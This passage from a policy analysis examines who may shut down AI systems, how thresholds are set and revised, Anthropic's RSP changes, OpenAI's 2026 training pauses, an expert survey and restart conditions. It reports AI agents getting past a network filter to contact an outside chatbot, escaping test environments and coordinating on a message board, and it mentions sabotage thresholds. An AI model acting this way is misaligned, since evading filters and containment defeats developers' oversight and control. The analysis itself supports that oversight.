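| Any one of the three | 87.5% | 5.9% |
| At least two | 50% | 0.12% |
| All three | 12.5% | 0.0008% |

Letting any one party stop the system has an expected cost of about $1.8 million a month, compared with about $5 million if two must agree, nearly all of it from missed dangers. These figures use the earlier costs of $10 million for a needless stop and $1 billion for a missed danger, and assume a 1% chance each month that the system is dangerous. For an internal test or a new chatbot, it therefore makes sense to let each of several parties stop the system on its own.

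For a system that people cannot do without, however, requiring two parties to agree to a shutdown can cost less than letting any one party order it. If the model helps to run a power grid and a needless stop would also cost $1 billion, letting any one party act would cost almost $60 million a month, while requiring two to agree would cost about $6 million. A regulator that could act alone would then itself be a danger, unless it was limited to mild measures or the grid had a tested fallback.

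The calculation makes both arrangements look somewhat better than they would be, because the three parties would not be independent. They would read the same test results and might all trust the same faulty monitor. Each may also wait for the others to act, as the riders at Davis station seem to have done, so giving more people the power to stop a system helps only if each of them believes that using that power is their job.

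### The refinery rule

Under California's safety rule for oil refineries, any employee, including a contractor's, has the authority to recommend partly or completely shutting down a unit because of a hazard. The qualified operator in charge of the unit has the authority to order the shutdown without a manager's approval. Because the operator makes the decision, a worker who smells gas doesn't have to know how to halt the process safely.

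The rule separates the job of noticing a danger from the authority to stop the machine. This suits a plant where an abrupt halt can cause an explosion, and it would suit many AI systems because stopping them abruptly can also cause harm. For example, a nurse who saw the triage model place a stroke patient at the back of the queue could recommend a stop to the senior doctor on duty. The doctor would know whether the paper protocol was ready and could decide at once, without calling the supplier.

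A refinery-style rule might have helped OpenAI in May, when a team first noticed the agents' message board. The team could have sent a recommendation to one named person in charge of the tests, who would then have known about the board when the software store failed in July. But the rule might not have changed the decision of 27 June to continue, because it allows an operator to stop but does not require it. A developer that copied the rule would also have to pause by default, as OpenAI now does for severe alerts, and protect employees whose recommendations turn out to be wrong.

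## Who sets the thresholds, who changes them and when a system may restart

At a refinery, technical standards and the plant's licence normally set the limits at which a unit must stop. The operator who may shut the unit down can ignore a limit to keep producing, but cannot raise it. At an AI developer, the same people often set the limits and decide whether to stop. When a test score nears the level at which they promised to stop, they can keep the promise, break it or rewrite it. Rewriting the promise is the most tempting choice because they can then continue without breaking it.

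Developers who raise a limit may be acting in good faith. People examine a limit most closely when it is about to restrict them, and a limit written years earlier for systems that nobody had built will have real faults. A developer who looks for those faults only at that point will find good reasons to raise the limit, and will seldom search as hard for reasons to lower it. Someone who gains nothing from keeping the system running could weigh the same reasons more evenly. But outsiders usually know less about the system, and the developer has to persuade them before a faulty limit can be corrected.

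Anthropic's safety framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July. Under this policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development may continue. They also propose changes to the policy, but the board must approve each change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees separate from the board. The approval requirement is a real check on their power, though it remains inside the company.

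### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep risks "below acceptable levels", in the words of *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). Anthropic wrote in the original version that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if they got ahead of the company's safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

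Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, consider it the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic now keeps two lists, one of precautions it plans to take whatever its competitors do, and a more demanding one that it recommends to the whole industry. Of the second list, the current version states that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". What remains of the pledge depends on competitors:

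| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence shows that no competitor is close | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good |
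| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table has no row for a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which may well be the usual case. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the gap between leading American developers is often only a few months. The company also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, and version 3.1 made explicit that it remains free to do so. This commits it to nothing, because a company is always free to pause.

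Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Second, governments had moved slowly on safety and now gave priority to competitiveness. Third, a single company might be unable to build the safeguards needed for the highest levels of capability. The research organisation RAND considers security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined those safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

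These rest on an argument about collective action. If a careful developer stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic admits this situation "has not yet arisen".

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments. Some conclude that no developer's safety promises are worth anything. Anthropic can reply that it always described the policy as a living document. That answers the charge of breaking the rules on revision, but not the complaint that people relied on the pledge. Some critics recall employees telling them that the policy tied the company's hands.

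The argument about collective action is serious, and it applies to any promise that a single company makes. But accepting it means dropping the pledge when competitors keep going, which is when the pledge matters most. A promise to pause does little if the company would lose little by pausing, and what it would lose depends mainly on whether its competitors continue.

### Thresholds that moved as models approached them

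On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, defined as the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. The company added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder, and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. The present threshold for automated research is much higher. It is met if models can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation. A separate entry, on AI systems that could sabotage the work they are trusted with, covers some of the same danger at lower levels of ability.

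Anthropic revised the doubling test in April and again in July. Suppose AI progress normally multiplies the effective computing behind a model by 9 each year. Doubling the pace would mean two years' progress in one, or a factor of 81. Now suppose a chip shortage would have cut the yearly factor to 3, but research done by AI brought it back to 9. Automation has doubled the pace compared with what it would have been, but the overall pace is unchanged, so the threshold is not met under the July wording. Anthropic's concern is runaway acceleration, and it reasons that a steady pace may simply continue. That is defensible, but a model could then be doing a great deal of the company's research without meeting the test.

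Earlier revisions were similar. In 2024 Anthropic found that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and the next version allowed six months. Under that version, a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own led to further study instead of automatically triggering stricter safeguards. In May 2025, the month stricter security rules first applied to some of its models, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers those rules had to protect against.

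The company gave a reason for each change, for instance that three months had encouraged hurried testing and that few employees were in a position to steal a model. Some revisions also made the policy stricter, such as one in April 2026 that let the trust demand an outside review of the company's risk reports. Still, the company loosened several limits at about the time they would have begun to constrain it, which is what one would expect when the same organisation writes and applies the limits.

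In August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework while still assessing Astra's cyber capabilities. It could have redefined "critical" during the assessment, but it later rated Astra at that level. After the Hugging Face breach, the company tightened its rules by adopting a new procedure for severe alerts.

### What experts think about who should decide

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked experts for their views in September and October 2024. They invited 379 people, of whom 268 belonged to a network that advises the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and 111 were other AI researchers. Of these, 166 took part and 116 finished. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Their average ratings include:

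| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how people set thresholds | 1.54 |
| Accredited third parties should check whether a system exceeds a threshold | 1.28 |
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people should set thresholds | 1.08 |
| AI companies should check whether a system exceeds a threshold | 0.79 |
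| Capability thresholds should help decide whether to shut down a deployed system | 0.71 |
| Governments alone should set thresholds | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

Survey participants disagreed most strongly with letting companies set the thresholds alone. They were firmer about shutting down a deployed system (1.07) when the threshold was a "red line", an ability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards. They were almost evenly balanced on a strict rule against deploying any system that exceeds a risk threshold, mainly because risk estimates are unreliable.

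The sample cannot represent all experts, because more than half of those invited did not take part, and about 61% of the respondents who gave a location lived in the United States, Britain or France. Participants were not asked whether thresholds were a good idea, so the questions may have encouraged them to accept thresholds. Participants supported taking advice from nearly every group, from academics (1.43) to the general public (0.66), so the ranking is more informative than the scores. They did not have to choose what should happen when a panel disagrees.

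Comparisons between industry and everyone else are weaker still. People in the private sector were less keen on telling an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold (an average of 0.5 against 1.33). But this comparison may rest on as few as 12 people in the private sector and 33 others, because the published averages for the two groups are all exact multiples of 1/12 and 1/33 respectively. The rejection of company control is much better supported, because about 126 people answered that question and the average was far from zero.

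### Alternatives to the developer

A legislature can write the criteria and leave officials to update some of them. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security would revise the definitions of the companies and systems covered within 90 days of enactment and then every year. The U.S. House text does not give the Secretary the same power over the definition of "covered incident", so the official who orders shutdowns could not rewrite the grounds for ordering one. This is the arrangement's best feature, but it also means that only Congress could close the gap if the exception for structured testing turned out to protect escaped agents. A Secretary who wanted to spare a particular company might also revise the definitions to exclude its systems.

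Standards bodies could move faster than Congress, and a shared standard would let outsiders compare companies. Anthropic's policy suggests that such bodies and auditors could judge developers' safety arguments until regulators are ready. The main objection is that most of the people who know enough to write the standards work for the companies concerned. For example, Anthropic is drafting its scale for filter bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. US stock exchanges have the same conflict of interest when they draft the rules for halting trading, but the SEC has to approve those rules.

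In September 2026 Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access like that of employees. Amodei reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has since begun working with some. Such evaluators could see evidence that never reaches the public. An evaluator at OpenAI in May might have heard about the agents' message board and asked why the tests were still running. But noticing a danger doesn't give evaluators the authority to stop it, and a company that admits them voluntarily can also send them away. Under the law Amodei now proposes, Mathur reports, regulators could act on evaluators' findings by blocking the training, internal use or commercial release of a model whose risks they found unacceptable.

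Evaluators also need independence and time. Anthropic's rules for reviewers of its risk reports bar anyone with a financial interest in the company and advise against teams that depend entirely on AI developers for their income. The trust must approve the choice of reviewer. The reviewer receives the report within a week of the board receiving it and then has 30 days to comment publicly, so the company may already have acted by the time the comments appear. The policy requires a review only if the trust asks for one, or if a report covers a highly capable model and its public version omits important information.

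The White House accord of 29 September, which six technology companies signed with President Trump, relies on outside auditors and committees of each company's board. Its best feature is that competitors accepted the same duties together, so none has to fear being the only careful one. Its weakness is that nobody can enforce it. An audit may also test only whether a company followed its own procedures. Anthropic already commissions a review of this kind about once a year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such an auditor could confirm that xAI had made its "overall judgment" about a model without checking whether the judgment was sound.

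People affected by a system have no sales to protect, and they may notice harms that nobody else is tracking. Some of Schuett and colleagues' participants warned that affected people often lack the technical knowledge to contribute. Amsterdam's experience suggests that lack of authority is a bigger obstacle. The Participation Council understood the city's welfare model well enough to object to it but could only advise. The city overruled the council and later abolished it.

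These groups can divide the job. For the hospital's triage model, patients' representatives and the board could decide how many dangerous misrankings are tolerable, since that is a question about acceptable harm. Statisticians could decide how to count the misrankings, and an outside body could check the count. The senior doctor on duty would apply the limit but could not raise it.

### Changing a threshold safely

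Whoever writes a threshold will sometimes get it wrong, and a bad threshold can do harm every day until someone corrects it. Five rules make it harder to weaken a threshold for convenience, but some of them also slow down honest corrections.

The first is to state the reason for every change. This takes about an hour, even in an emergency, and it gives critics a reason they can test. When Anthropic stopped sharing fully unredacted risk reports with all its regular-clearance staff in July 2026 and promised them to at least 200 employees instead, it explained that some information had become too sensitive for a growing company.

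A developer that changes a threshold can keep a record of the old value with little effort. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original wording of former safety goals, with the dates on which the company set and completed them. Such a record matters most when changes are small. If a developer raises a limit by 10% five times, each step looks modest, but the final limit is 61% above the first.

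Advance notice conflicts more directly with speed. Anthropic's policy lets a new version take effect on the day it is published, so outsiders may learn of a change only when it is too late to object. A month's notice would solve this, but it should apply only to loosening a limit, because waiting a month to tighten one that was letting dangerous systems through would be reckless. For the triage model, a month's delay in relaxing an overly strict limit would add only about a 3% chance of another needless stop. The delay would be much worse for an online shop whose sales had grown so much that its refund agent exceeded the old limit every day. The shop could use a temporary exception, if someone other than the agent's manager grants it and it expires when the notice period ends.

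Loosening a threshold can be made harder than tightening it because a missed danger does more harm than a needless shutdown, and because the developer has an interest in keeping the system running. For a hospital's triage model, one doctor might be allowed to lower the limit on misranked patients at once, while raising it would need the patient-safety committee's approval. The limit may then drop after every scare and stay there because nobody finds the time to raise it. If a doctor cut it from five misranked patients to three, the hospital would withdraw a sound model in about one fortnight in seven, compared with one in sixty before. Emergency tightening should therefore lapse after a few months unless the committee confirms it.

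Sometimes it is unclear whether a change makes a shutdown condition stricter or looser. If a city switches from comparing false positive rates to comparing positive predictive value (PPV), its trigger becomes stricter for some systems and more lenient for others. Anthropic described its April revision of the research threshold as mostly a clarification. A cautious rule would treat any change as a loosening if its direction is unclear.

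The last rule is that nobody may loosen a threshold during an incident. China's stock-market circuit breaker is a counterexample, because the breaker itself appeared to be doing damage and the regulator was right to suspend it within days. To allow for such cases, an independent body could grant a one-off exception, but any permanent change would wait until the incident was over.

Someone also has to define when an incident begins, because otherwise a developer could rewrite the threshold the day before. The hospital could freeze its limit once the count reached four. A capability threshold stated in words has no such number, but it could be frozen once the developer can no longer confidently rule out that a model has reached it. By that standard, Anthropic's rewrite in February 2026 came very close to the point where the company should have waited for outside approval.

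### When a stopped system may run again

Restart conditions can be manipulated in the same way. A developer losing money can decide that a small repair is enough, and an official who dislikes the company can keep asking for more. In June 2026 Anthropic called for the conditions for both stopping and resuming to be set in advance. The government's order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that month showed why, because Anthropic could not tell which of several reported objections it had to meet.

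The AI Kill Switch Act would give a company ways to contest an order in the first days or weeks after it is issued, but no procedure for showing later that it has repaired the fault. The Secretary could presumably lift the order, but the bill sets no test or deadline for doing so.

A good restart condition has to require enough evidence that the repair worked, which can take more tests than people expect. Suppose that an agent escapes from its test environment in 1 run out of 1,000, and engineers believe they have fixed the weakness. They run it 1,000 more times without an escape. Even if the repair did nothing, they would have had about a 37% chance of seeing that result. To reduce that chance to 5%, they would need about 3,000 clean runs. These have to be new tests, because a repair designed around the original escape will pass a repeat of it. If the engineers can show exactly why the agent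 escaped and why it no longer can, they may need fewer runs.

A date is easier to set than a test, and customers can plan around it, but the danger may still be there when the pause ends. If the developer must instead wait for proof that the danger is gone, the pause may never end, as could have happened if officials had insisted on a filter that nobody could bypass. The two work better together, for example if a developer names a date for reviewing the evidence, states the test that the system must pass by then, and extends the pause if the system fails.

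Under Anthropic's remaining pledge, if the company is far ahead and delays a model because it cannot show that the model is safe, its duty to delay ends once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. This restart condition follows from the argument about collective action, but it means that a competitor's progress could release Anthropic from its pledge without making either company's model any safer.

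### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI stopped some of its training twice in the months after the Hugging Face breach. In August it paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for models it meant to deploy. The pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and the use of tools for its most capable models. It said it would resume training when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

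This restart condition depends on judgement, and the company that wants to resume makes that judgement. The condition does not specify which safeguards are missing or what would show that they work. Outsiders therefore cannot use it to tell whether training should still be paused, and they rely on OpenAI to announce that the pause has ended.

By contrast, no alarm prompted Anthropic's delay at the end of November. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company paused general releases of new advanced models and postponed the start of its next model's training from November to January. It also introduced a 14-day wait before using newly trained models in research on their successors. Mathur adds that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security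 problems in its internal systems.

The delay has an end date, but when it ends again depends on the company's judgement. According to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, the company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic has described the work it wants to finish, which gives outsiders more information than a promise to wait until it is confident. It is disputed whether the company's own satisfaction is a high enough standard. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi calls even the best practice Anthropic hopes others will copy "woefully inadequate".

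Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the pause, according to the headline of *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026), and HuffPost Greece reported a rise of 8%. One day's trading is weak evidence, and Amodei describes the delays as costly, but the rise suggests that a short, planned pause may harm a developer less than people assume when they argue that competition makes pausing impossible.

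OpenAI has since proposed that developers make a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, before further training. This would put the burden of proof on developers, and a safety case can account for dangers that no single test measures. Experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues gave moderate support (0.97) to requiring a safety case once a model exceeds a capability threshold.

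It is hard to decide whether the argument is good enough. Anthropic's policy also relies on "strong arguments" for safety, but the company acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It concludes that third parties should probably determine which arguments are adequate. If a developer both writes and accepts the safety case, the case amounts to a detailed statement of the company's own confidence. If an outside reviewer could reject the case, the developer could actually fail to meet the restart condition.
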